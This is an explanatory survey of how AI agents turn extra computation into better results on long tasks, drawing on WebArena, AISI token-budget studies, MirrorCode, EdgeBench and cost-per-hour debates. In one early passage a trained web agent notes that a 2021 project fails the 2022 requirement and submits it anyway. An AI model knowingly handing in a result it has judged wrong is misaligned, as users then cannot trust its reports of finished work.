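Shen and colleagues compared the two ways of extending a single attempt. They drew 62 tasks at random from WebArena, a set of working website replicas that includes a shop, a forum and a map service. Most tasks take about six steps, and they allowed the agent 30.

Researchers tested three ways for a web-browsing agent to spend more computation. To make it act more, they told it to think again whenever it declared a task finished, and it could then continue browsing. To make it think longer, they told it to wait and reconsider one to four times before each action. They also sampled three, five or seven candidate actions at every step and took the most common one.

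Re-checking raised the success rate from about 23% to at least 28%. With longer thinking, the rate levelled off near 26%, and voting raised it the least despite using the most tokens. When asked to re-check, the agent changed its action about a quarter of the time. In one case, it noticed that it had only displayed an address that the task required it to change. When asked to think longer, it changed its action only 15% of the time, mostly by reordering the same subtasks. With too much re-checking, the agent began to replace right answers with wrong ones.

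A gain of five percentage points on 62 tasks is only about three tasks, so its size is very uncertain. Extra steps also took little compute in this setup, because the agent saw only the three most recent pages and a list of its past actions, so its input grew slowly. An agent that rereads its whole history would use more compute on each step than on the one before.

Shen and colleagues then trained the same model to use extra steps well, raising the step limit from 10 to 30 as training went on. Its success rate on all 812 WebArena tasks rose from 18.3% to 26.1%. Training with a limit of 30 from the start gave only 19.0%. In a companion experiment on live websites, the trained agent searched and backtracked more and wrote less reasoning at each step. This wasn't always an improvement. When asked for a software project created in 2022, the agent found one from 2021, wrote that it didn't meet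 the criteria, and submitted it anyway.

### Several attempts at the same task

An agent can use more computation by attempting the whole task several times in parallel. The harness starts k attempts from the same point, none of which can see the others, and then chooses one result. This takes k times as much computation as one attempt, plus the computation needed to choose, but with enough machines the user waits only for the slowest attempt.

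If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance of success in one attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.99% |
| 30% | 97% | almost certain |

When p is small, a 90% chance of at least one success takes about 2.3/p attempts, or 230 if p is 1%.

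The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gives the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, applies to one task at a time and overestimates success when p is an average over many tasks. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, ran a small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, on BrowseComp. It answered 27% of the questions correctly in a single attempt and 59% at least once in eight attempts. With p = 0.27, the formula predicts 92%. The prediction is too high because the questions differ in difficulty, and eight attempts add little on a question that the model almost never gets right.

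Finding the successful attempt is the larger problem. A harness that picks one at random succeeds with probability p, however many attempts it makes. It achieves the rate in the formula only with a verifier that always recognizes success. An imperfect verifier can limit how much extra attempts help. If 1% of attempts are right, and the verifier accepts all of those and 5% of the wrong ones, then 10,000 attempts yield 100 right answers and 495 wrong ones that pass. Only about one in six accepted answers is right, and more attempts don't change that proportion.

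In two studies, making more attempts produced a right answer more often, but systems had trouble selecting it. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 samples on a set of hard geometry problems raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 60.3% to 68.9%. The share for which the system selected a right answer barely changed, from 37.9% to 38.0%. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in agents doing search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Going from one attempt to four raised the rate of at least one success by about half, but the agents couldn't reliably pick out the successful attempt by judging each one, comparing them in pairs or voting. Using GPT-5 as an outside judge generally worked less well than letting models judge their own attempts.

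When a program can score every attempt, picking the best one is easy, and running several attempts in parallel can beat running one for longer. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents built on a 27-billion-parameter model improve a program that classifies the nodes of a network. Agents averaged 52.0 points after six hours and 52.7 after twelve, so two six-hour attempts were a better use of the time than one twelve-hour attempt. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of N attempts is on average about σ√(2 ln N) above the mean for large N, where σ is the standard deviation. Parallel attempts therefore help most when scores vary widely, and each additional attempt adds less than the one before.

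Using compute on one long attempt works better than dividing it among separate attempts when later steps build on earlier ones. Ten separate attempts to rewrite Bun, each with a tenth of the compute, would probably have produced ten unfinished programs.

### Choosing among long attempts

An agent's record of one attempt at a task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a judge can't read eight of them in one context, as it could with a chatbot's short answers. Lee and colleagues compared several ways of handling this on six sets of search and research tasks, with eight attempts at each task. The scores below are averages for GLM-4.7-Flash.

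| Method | Cost added to the eight attempts | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A single attempt, for comparison | | 30.0 |
| Take the most common answer | None | 32.8 |
| Take the attempt with the fewest tool calls | None | 34.7 |
| Take the answer with the highest stated confidence | None | 39.0 |
| Summarize every attempt, then write an answer | 41% | 41.2 |
| Write an answer from the eight final answers | 3.7% | 42.6 |
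| Let another agent search the eight records | 5.7% | 47.9 |

The agent in the last row starts with the eight final answers. Where they disagree, it searches the records by keyword and reads only the relevant steps. It can't use more tokens than fit in one context window, however many attempts there are. On BrowseComp it scored 56%, close to the 59% of questions for which at least one attempt was right. BrowseComp suits this method because its answers are hard to find but fairly easy to check.

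Voting doesn't work on long reports because no two are the same, so Lee and colleagues used the score of a single attempt for those tasks. The best answer may be one that none of the eight attempts produced. On difficult medical questions that call for long answers, the agent that searched the records and wrote a new answer scored 28.0, compared with 8.7 for a single attempt. Summarizing every attempt first lowered the score to 7.4, apparently because the summaries lost too much detail.

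### Tree search over text

An agent that starts over after a failure discards the stages it got right. If a task has ten stages and the agent has an even chance of passing each, a complete attempt succeeds once in 1,024 tries on average. An agent that can check each stage and repeat only the ones it fails needs an average of 20 stage attempts. Tree search is meant to reduce computation in a similar way, by returning to a promising intermediate point and branching from there.

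Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method, uses breadth-first or depth-first search to explore alternative reasoning steps. The model proposes several next steps, rates the resulting partial solutions and continues from the best. If it keeps five partial solutions and proposes five continuations of each, every level after the first takes 25 proposals and 25 ratings, where ordinary reasoning would take one step. These steps change nothing outside the model, so backtracking requires only more tokens.

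*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), which applies Monte Carlo tree search to an agent's actions. Selection and backup work much as they do in games, but at the end of a branch the model writes k candidate actions. The program carries out each one in the environment, then lets the agent continue quickly until the task ends or the agent reaches a depth limit. The program runs 50 to 200 of these rounds before choosing an action.

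An agent that searches over five candidates for 50 rounds, with 20 steps to the end of the task, runs 5,000 steps before it commits to one action. Running those steps one after another takes about 14 hours at ten seconds per step. By comparison, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds.

A language model can word the same command in many ways, and a simple search treats each wording as a separate branch. In chess, two proposals of the same move are identical, so the program can add up their visits. Voting on each action is simpler than search, but it can also count different wordings separately. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), the success rate on one set of web tasks rose from 38.8% with one candidate action to 43.2% with ten, and twenty brought no further gain. On another set, it fell from 22.6% with one candidate to 15.1% with twenty, probably because actions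 that meant the same thing split the vote.

Comparing branches is also harder than in a game. *TreeSeeker* (2026) notes that a half-finished web investigation consists of partial answers, conflicting sources and open questions. These have no built-in score, so agents usually ask a language model to rate them, which reintroduces the imperfect verifier problem at every branch.

A search over real actions must also be able to return to earlier states, which software often allows. *TreeFlex* (2026) describes one system, SWE-Search, that stores every version of the code it is editing so that it can return to any of them. Going back is harder on websites. Another system in *TreeFlex* returns to an earlier page by resetting the site and replaying its actions, so trying a new branch 20 steps in means repeating those 20 steps first. Resetting also doesn't undo some actions on a live site, such as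 payments.

An agent can avoid irreversible mistakes by trying its actions in a simulation first. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026), one model predicts how the environment would respond, and the agent plays out several candidate attempts against these predictions. The system then selects the attempt with the best predicted outcome. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps, GPT-5.4 succeeded 52.3% of the time with one simulated attempt and 65.3% with sixteen. The simulation takes additional computation, and inaccurate predictions can lead the system to select a worse attempt.

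Looking ahead takes little computation when there are few possible actions and the rules are known. In *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models*, Li, Yan and Mortazavi (2026) used a simulated kitchen in which a program can list every valid action and its exact result. The language model chooses from this list, so it doesn't have to predict the results itself. They limited the lookahead to one step and omitted it in a household simulation where the agent couldn't know the results in advance.

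### Delegating to subagents

An agent can also divide a task and give the parts to other agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that writes a plan and starts three to five subagents. Each subagent keeps its own record, searches the web and reports its findings, and the lead agent then decides whether to start more. Running the subagents and their searches in parallel cut the time for complex queries by up to 90%.

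Dividing a task among subagents with separate records can save a lot of reading. The agent that read 20 million tokens in 200 turns could in principle hand the work to ten subagents for 20 turns each. Each would read 190,000 tokens, for a total of 1.9 million. But the subagents may do far more work in total than one agent would. Anthropic found that single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many as chats.

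On Anthropic's own research test, a team of agents led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 working alone. Anthropic says such systems work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on the problem, so this comparison doesn't show that delegation makes better use of a fixed budget.

Delegation goes wrong when subtasks overlap or depend on one another. After a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent researched the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. The lead agent also waited for every subagent in a group to finish, so one slow search could delay the rest. Anthropic considered most coding tasks poorly suited to delegation because they had fewer parts that agents could work on separately, but it based that judgment on 2025 models, before the Bun project.

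Agents can also cooperate without dividing the task. Wang and colleagues gave ten agents the same problem and a shared forum where they could post what they had learned. On the network-classification task, these teams averaged 79.0 points, while the best of ten isolated agents averaged 69.1 for the same number of agent-hours. Teams generally did worse when one agent assigned the work. Every agent could test its own ideas against an automatic score, so there was less need for a manager than in a research project whose parts someone has to divide and recombine.

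## How much more can agents do with a larger budget?

Agents usually succeed more often on long tasks when they can use more tokens, but the gain depends heavily on the task. On a set of difficult medical questions, a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. In a simulated attack on a company network, no agent reached the end with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

Both results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt.

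### One method for seven benchmarks

The main experiment used five benchmarks to test three generations of models each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). For two more benchmarks, both on cybersecurity, McFadyen and colleagues reused results from earlier AISI tests, which covered ten models on one and five on the other. The newest model in those tests was Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

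| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Jobs at a computer's command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software projects | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 12 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | Expert questions from many fields | 100 | 5 million |
| HealthBench Hard | Medical advice, marked against doctors' criteria | 100 | 10 million |
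| Cyber CTFs | Short hacking exercises | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | A 32-step attack on a simulated network | 1 | 100 million |

The budgets cover both what an agent reads and what it writes. Agents followed the ReAct loop and compacted their records whenever these passed 130,000 tokens. In the main experiment, they could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the attempts, the harness gave no feedback beyond confirming that it had saved each answer. In the other half, it told the agent whether the answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the attempt ended at the first fully correct answer. Each model made five attempts at every task under each condition. An attempt also ended if a judge model decided that at least three answers in a row were equivalent.

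On every benchmark with right and wrong answers, an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was right. This overstates the success of agents without feedback, which may not know which answer to submit. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents that found a right answer kept it.

### Where the extra tokens helped

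To see what the large budgets added, McFadyen and colleagues worked out how many tokens published tests of each benchmark usually allow, then compared scores at that limit with scores at the full budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Full budget | Average gain in percentage points | Gain for each tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
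| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column, calculated from the others, puts the benchmarks on a common scale. Scores on TerminalBench rose by only 1.3 ± 1.0 points, but its budget grew by only 37%. At the same rate, a tenfold increase would add about nine points, nearly as much as on FrontierMath. This estimate is rough because the measured gain varied so much between models. The gains on FrontierMath (± 11.0) and HLE (± 10.4) also varied greatly, and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks.

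The gains in the table are in percentage points, but AISI has also published larger figures that appear to be relative. *More compute, more capability* (a July 2026 post) reports a gain of about 22% on mathematical and academic tasks when budgets rise from 1 million tokens to 10 million (5 million for HLE). On FrontierMath, the average success rate rose from about 51% to 62.5%, a gain of 11.7 points, or 23% in relative terms. On HLE, a gain of 22 points would exceed the whole gain from 64,000 tokens upward. The post's figure of about 25% for software engineering is presumably relative too.

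McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as having leveled off if, at the full budget, its score was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench, as were all ten on the short hacking exercises. On HealthBench, all six had leveled off within 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving. Without feedback, five of the six leveled off on HLE somewhere between 64,000 and 5 million tokens, and there was no clear pattern on SWE-Bench Pro. Two of the five models leveled off on the network attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably because it was stuck at an early stage and Mythos Preview probably because it had completed most of the steps.

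A curve can also flatten because attempts end before agents use all their tokens. Without feedback, 94% of FrontierMath attempts and 98% of HLE attempts ended because the agent kept giving the same answer. TerminalBench was the only benchmark where a large share of attempts, 34%, ran out of tokens. The rule that ended attempts after repeated answers may have stopped some that would have recovered, so the flat stretches partly reflect how the tests were run.

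### What agents did with the extra tokens

Agents used some of the tokens to correct themselves. Allowing more than one answer raised success rates by between 6.4 points (FrontierMath) and 17.3 points (HLE). Feedback mattered most on HLE, where further answers added 25.2 points when agents were told whether each was right and 9.3 when they weren't. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions, so agents couldn't try every option. But people asking questions at the edge of human knowledge rarely have anyone to tell them whether an answer is right, so the 9.3-point gain is the better guide to ordinary use. Software is an exception because agents can often check their answers by running tests.

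McFadyen and colleagues also calculated the effect of splitting the full budget into ten short attempts instead of using it on one long one. On HLE, the chance of at least one success rose from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench, it rose by only three to six percentage points, and only when the total budget was close to its maximum. Below that, each short attempt had too few tokens to make useful progress. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better with a single long attempt.

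On HealthBench, longer attempts added almost nothing, while ten short ones raised success from 50.1% to 78.4%. Part of that gain may be luck in the scoring. An attempt succeeded if a judge model scored it above 0.38, where the maximum was 1, and the model's scores typically differed from those of stronger judges by 0.24. An agent credited with the best of ten scores benefits from errors in its favor. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the errors cancel out because scores were too high about as often as too low, but that applies only when scores are averaged.

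Newer models did better with large budgets mainly because they could solve more tasks, and solve them more consistently. The newest model's chance of solving a hacking exercise of average difficulty at least twice in five attempts was about 49 percentage points higher than the oldest model's. On SWE-Bench Pro, the difference was under 4 points. Token savings were less consistent. The newest model used about a quarter as many tokens as the oldest to solve a hacking exercise and about two-thirds as many on TerminalBench, but there was no clear change on FrontierMath or HLE.

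AISI concludes that newer models turn extra tokens into larger gains. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, finds only that the largest budget a model can use productively has grown over time, with no consistent trend in the gain per token. The detailed results of McFadyen and colleagues are consistent with both findings. Once models began to succeed at all, newer ones improved faster with extra tokens on the hacking exercises, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but hardly faster on the other three benchmarks where the comparison was possible.

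### Longer tasks need more tokens

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 AISI post on work with the security company Irregular, reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Steady gains of this kind can come from different tasks becoming solvable at different budgets, rather than from every task becoming slightly easier with each doubling. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues examined individual tasks and found that success on a given task tends to rise within a fairly narrow range of token counts. Below that range agents nearly always fail, and above it their success levels off. Suppose that ten tasks need 1 million tokens each, ten more need 2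 million, ten more need 4 million, and so on. Each doubling of the budget then lets agents solve ten more tasks, so the overall success rate rises in even steps.

Tasks that take skilled people longer tend to need more tokens. AISI found the fewest tokens with which any agent had completed each of 211 software tasks that METR had timed and 78 of AISI's own hacking tasks. Token use rose with task length, although the variation around the trend was large. AISI's rough figures are thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week.

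The exact relation is less clear. AISI describes it as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, without stating which quantity the exponent applies to. The natural reading would be

tokens = c × (human time)^a, with a between 0.7 and 1.0.

But then an hour-long task would need only 18 to 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. AISI's examples go from thousands of tokens to millions, a factor of about 1,000, which requires an a of about 1.7. If human time instead grows as tokens^0.7 to tokens^1.0, the hour-long task needs 60 to 350 times as many tokens. That is closer to AISI's examples, but it is still a guess about what AISI fitted.

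Two long projects support a figure of millions of tokens for each hour of human work. AISI estimates that the simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, so a minimum of 30 million tokens comes to 1.5 million per hour. The agents that rewrote Bun used about 79 billion tokens on work that Sumner estimated at three engineer-years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 13 million per hour. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first is based on a minimum and the second on a total. One reason to expect more tokens per hour on longer tasks is that an agent rereads a growing record on every turn until compaction shortens it.

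Counting only the tokens a model writes can give very different results. Project Euler is a website of mathematical programming problems, and *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares the tokens that models wrote for each right answer with the time that the five fastest people took. For GPT-5.4, the number of tokens grew as human time to the power 0.64, so a problem that took people twice as long needed only about 1.6 times as many tokens. The comparison leaves out problems that the model solved less than half the time, where extra tokens would have helped least.

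Because longer tasks need more tokens, a success rate that rises with the budget can have two causes. The agent may be thinking harder about the same problem, or it may have time to finish a bigger job. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* argues that much of what people call inference scaling is agents finishing bigger jobs. On this view, an agent's use of compute grows in line with the size of the task, as a person's working hours do, until the task nears the limit of the agent's ability. Beyond that, even much more compute brings little improvement. An agent that stops halfway through a job at 10 million tokens needs more tokens, but more tokens will help much less if it has already tried every idea it has. A success rate measured at a single budget doesn't distinguish these two cases.

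### Agents that work for days

The AISI attempts ended at 100 million tokens or earlier. *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI built with METR, allowed up to a billion tokens for most tasks and more for the largest. Agents must rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing the source code. They can run the original program, read its documentation and check their own version against some of the tests. A task counts as solved only if the new program produces exactly the right output in every test, including the third or so that the agent never sees.

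The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that at the benchmark's launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had a solve rate of 56%, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. All the models reliably rebuilt the smallest programs, and none rebuilt any of the largest, although one attempt ran for 19 days. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to rebuild gotree, a set of bioinformatics tools with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI estimates that the same job would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. Even the best versions of gotree failed one of 2,001 tests, so they don't count as solutions under the benchmark's strict rule.

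The models had probably seen some of the original programs during training. Epoch AI found that they also rebuilt programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed to rebuild others they seemed to have memorized, but it could not rule out that memorization had helped.

MirrorCode's results may not be due to its larger budget alone. No model fully rebuilt any program in Yang and colleagues' ProgramBench, which had a six-hour limit, but those agents rarely ran out of time, so a longer limit alone would probably have changed little. MirrorCode also uses different programs and gives its agents a tool that scores their work on the visible tests. That tool may have helped as much as the extra tokens, since agents could see from their scores that they hadn't finished.

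*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team, tracks agents' scores hour by hour on 134 tasks in science, software, optimization, professional work, formal mathematics and games. Human experts' recorded effort averaged 57 hours per task. Agents worked on each task for at least 12 hours. They could test their work locally at any time and also submit it to a separate judge that scored it on hidden cases. Most of the tasks have no single right answer, so the score measures quality from 0 to 100. An agent's score at any point is its best result so far.

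| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

Every model kept improving with more time, but most of the gains came in the early hours. Opus 4.8 reached three quarters of its final score after two hours. Doubling its time to four hours added 6.7 points, and doubling it again to eight added 4.1. GLM-5.1 gained about as much from each of these doublings, but its score after 12 hours was still lower than Opus 4.8's after two.

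The ByteDance team fitted the average scores with an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic time scale:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S_max is the score at which the curve levels off, t_mid is the time the agent needs to reach half of that score, and β sets how steeply the curve rises. The team thinks the curve has this shape because finished parts of a task help the agent with the unfinished parts. In that case, the agent's progress with each doubling of time is roughly proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the share of the attainable score it already has. That product is 0.09 when x is 10% or 90%, and 0.25 when x is 50%. Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and it slows again near the end because little remains to be done. The middle of the curve is nearly straight, so the steady gain per doubling that AISI saw in its cyber tests may be the middle part of a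 similar curve.

The curve's very close fit is weak evidence for the explanation, because an average of best-so-far scores over 134 tasks can only rise, and rises smoothly, so any curve with three adjustable numbers should match it well. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points, compared with 0.39 for this one. A straight line on the logarithmic scale fitted clearly worse, with a typical error of 0.72 points, which is good evidence that the gains eventually shrink. The pattern held in smaller experiments with runs of 28 and 72 hours.

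*EdgeBench* tested whether long runs do more than give an agent extra chances to be lucky by having Opus 4.8 spend 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, either in one continuous run or in six separate two-hour runs. The continuous run averaged 43.0 points, while the best of the six shorter runs averaged 36.1. Separate runs had worked better on Wang and colleagues' network-classification problem, but in *EdgeBench* agents could build on what they had learned. On a task to reconstruct a gravitational-wave signal, one agent made 224 submissions, of which only 27 noticeably improved its score. But those gains accumulated, and the score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over 12 hours.

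*EdgeBench* measures its budget in hours, not tokens, so a model that runs on faster hardware gets more computation from the same budget. Some of the differences between models may therefore come from how fast each one is served.

### Models released since mid-2026

Tests of newer models are narrower, and suggest a better model often matters more than a bigger budget. In *OpenRUA* (2026), agents control robots by writing and running commands. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 24.0% of attempts with a median of 301 turns, while Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 75.0% with a median of 73 turns. All the models succeeded more often with more tokens, but with diminishing returns, and large differences between models remained at the highest budgets.

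*DecompGym* (2026) tests agents on designing algorithms that solve a problem by breaking it into parts, and allows ten attempts at each of 81 problems. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol never used a second attempt. A test like this can't measure how much a larger budget would help them, because the tasks don't require one.

The newest models still use a great many tokens on large tasks. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) tests whether models can rewrite working programs in another language. In October 2026 the leading model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 69.8% and used about 352 million tokens per test, seven times the limit in AISI's hacking exercises.

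### What a score at a fixed budget means

If an agent's success rate is still rising when its budget runs out, its score underestimates what it could do with a larger budget. The underestimate is largest for long tasks, because they need the most tokens and reach the cap first.

AISI estimated that the best models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours with the same increase in budget. For models released over the preceding year, the upward trend in time horizons was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so time horizons would double in about five eighths of the time.

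The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates beyond the longest task in the set, which takes 12 hours according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). Only six tasks take 8 hours or more. Even with the small budget, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. With so few long tasks that the best models fail, a small change in method could move the estimate a lot. AISI kept the cap of 2.5 million for its regular tracking partly because success rates without it were too high to calculate a time horizon.

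The Last Ones leaves more room to improve. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, with up to 100 million tokens each. A test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded no successes for either model. (The simulated network had no active defenses, and the agents started with access to it.)

This kind of lower bound assumes that someone or something can recognize a good answer. The curves from McFadyen and colleagues track the score of the best answer an agent has produced so far, so they can never fall. A real user gets the agent's final answer, and on HealthBench agents often replaced a good answer with a worse one. More tokens could therefore make an agent less useful while its curve stays flat or rises.

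A flat curve also doesn't prove that an agent has reached its limit. On HLE, Opus 4 had leveled off without feedback, but with feedback it was still improving at 5 million tokens. Better tools or a different harness might have a similar effect.

METR (2026) treats a model's score as a function of the money, time or tokens it may use, instead of choosing a single budget. Few developers publish enough data to plot such a curve. McFadyen and colleagues found that 42 of 61 published accounts of tests on these seven benchmarks gave no token limit. When an account does state its limits, readers can consider whether they affected the score. *E2E-SWE* (2026), for example, has agents build 186 programs from scratch within four hours, 1,000 turns and a million tokens of context, with no compaction. The model GLM-5.2 solved 22.2% of the tasks and took 138 turns on average, so the limit on turns probably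 made little difference, though the limits on time and context might have.

Measuring a whole curve takes a lot of computation, because the most informative attempts are the longest. Five attempts at each of 107 tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, could use about 27 billion tokens. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 attempts stopped at 1 million tokens each, 20 million in all, were enough to tell one generation of models from the next. *EdgeBench* scores from the first six and a half hours also predicted the rest of the 12-hour curve to within about a point. But both methods work best for tasks like those the agent is already solving. Jorgensen and colleagues found that the tasks a new model will solve for the first time are hard to predict, and the newest models gained most on those tasks in AISI's tests.

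## Do longer tasks cost more per hour of work?

If a larger budget lengthens an agent's time horizon, some of the growth in time horizons could come from higher spending rather than better models. Agents might then be able to do tasks that take people a month, but at a price nobody would pay.

Longer tasks would also cost more to give to a person, so rising bills don't by themselves show that agents cost more per hour of work on longer tasks. In January, METR (2026) estimated that agents' time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or about sevenfold growth per year. The cost of a task at the limit of an agent's ability could grow just as fast without agents becoming more expensive relative to people.

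Two measures take the length of the task into account. An agent's hourly cost is

hourly cost = cost of the agent's work on a task / hours a skilled human needs for the task.

An agent's hourly cost is the cost of running it on a task divided by the hours a person would take to do the same task. If an agent costs $6 to run on a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $3, even if it finishes in five minutes. Its cost ratio is the cost of its work divided by the cost of a human doing the same task. If the person earns $120 an hour, the cost ratio is 2.5%.

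### Ord's argument from METR's curves

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that hourly costs were probably rising. Over seven years, the parameter counts of leading models had grown about 4,000-fold, and the number of tokens they generated per task had grown about 100,000-fold. Efficiency had also improved enormously, so the net effect on cost was unclear.

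Ord asked METR for its costs, but the totals weren't suitable for this question because METR runs each model until its performance levels off, and sometimes spends many times more than the model needed to get there. Ord instead used a chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The chart plots each model's time horizon against the spending limit for one attempt. Any attempt unfinished at that limit counts as a failure.

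Both axes are logarithmic, and doubling both the budget and the time horizon leaves the hourly cost unchanged, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. For each model, Ord drew the line with the lowest hourly cost that touches its curve, and called the point of contact the model's "sweet spot". In percentage terms, the time horizon grows faster than the budget below the sweet spot and more slowly above it.

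At the sweet spots, where each model's hourly cost is lowest, costs ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. Hourly costs rise steeply as a model approaches its limit. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour at a time horizon of 45 minutes and $120 an hour at two hours, so the budget per attempt rose about 24-fold, from $10 to $240, while the time horizon less than tripled. At its full time horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, or about $525 for an attempt with a 50% chance of failing.

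To compare models near their limits, Ord also marked a "saturation point" on each curve, where a 10% larger budget lengthens the time horizon by only 1%. The 1% threshold is arbitrary, as Ord says. Models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that practical use of agents would fall further and further behind METR's trend.

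Ord acknowledged weaknesses in the data. The chart covered only a few models, and METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from those of o1, an especially expensive one, so the true costs could be several times lower. Some curves also turned upward at the end because agents waited until the last moment to submit their answers, which makes it hard to tell where those curves level off. In February 2026, Ord described the finding more cautiously as "weak evidence of a noisy trend" (Tremlett and Ord, 2026, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*).

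### Woodruff's reply

In a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, Woodruff used METR's records of individual attempts to reach the opposite conclusion. Woodruff estimated the cost of each attempt from its token count and the prices on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models. For each model, Woodruff then found the median cost ratio among successful attempts at tasks from about a fifth shorter to a little over a quarter longer than the model's 50% time horizon.

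For current leading models, the median ratio of AI cost to human cost was roughly 3%. At the human wage of $120 an hour that Ord uses, that comes to $3.60 an hour. The ratio had not risen as time horizons grew from minutes to hours. Among successful attempts, longer tasks had lower cost ratios than shorter ones, though Woodruff warns that this probably reflects which long tasks the models could do.

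Woodruff also calculated how fast time horizons would have grown if users had refused to spend more than a set fraction of the human cost. This "affordable" time horizon is the longest task for which

P(success) × P(cost is within the cap, given success) ≥ 50%.

Suppose an agent completes 70% of two-hour tasks, and 80% of those successes cost less than the cap. The agent then completes 56% of two-hour tasks for less than the cap, so two-hour tasks are within its affordable time horizon. With a cap of 1/32 of the human cost, affordable time horizons have doubled about every three months since 2024, almost exactly as fast as with no cap.

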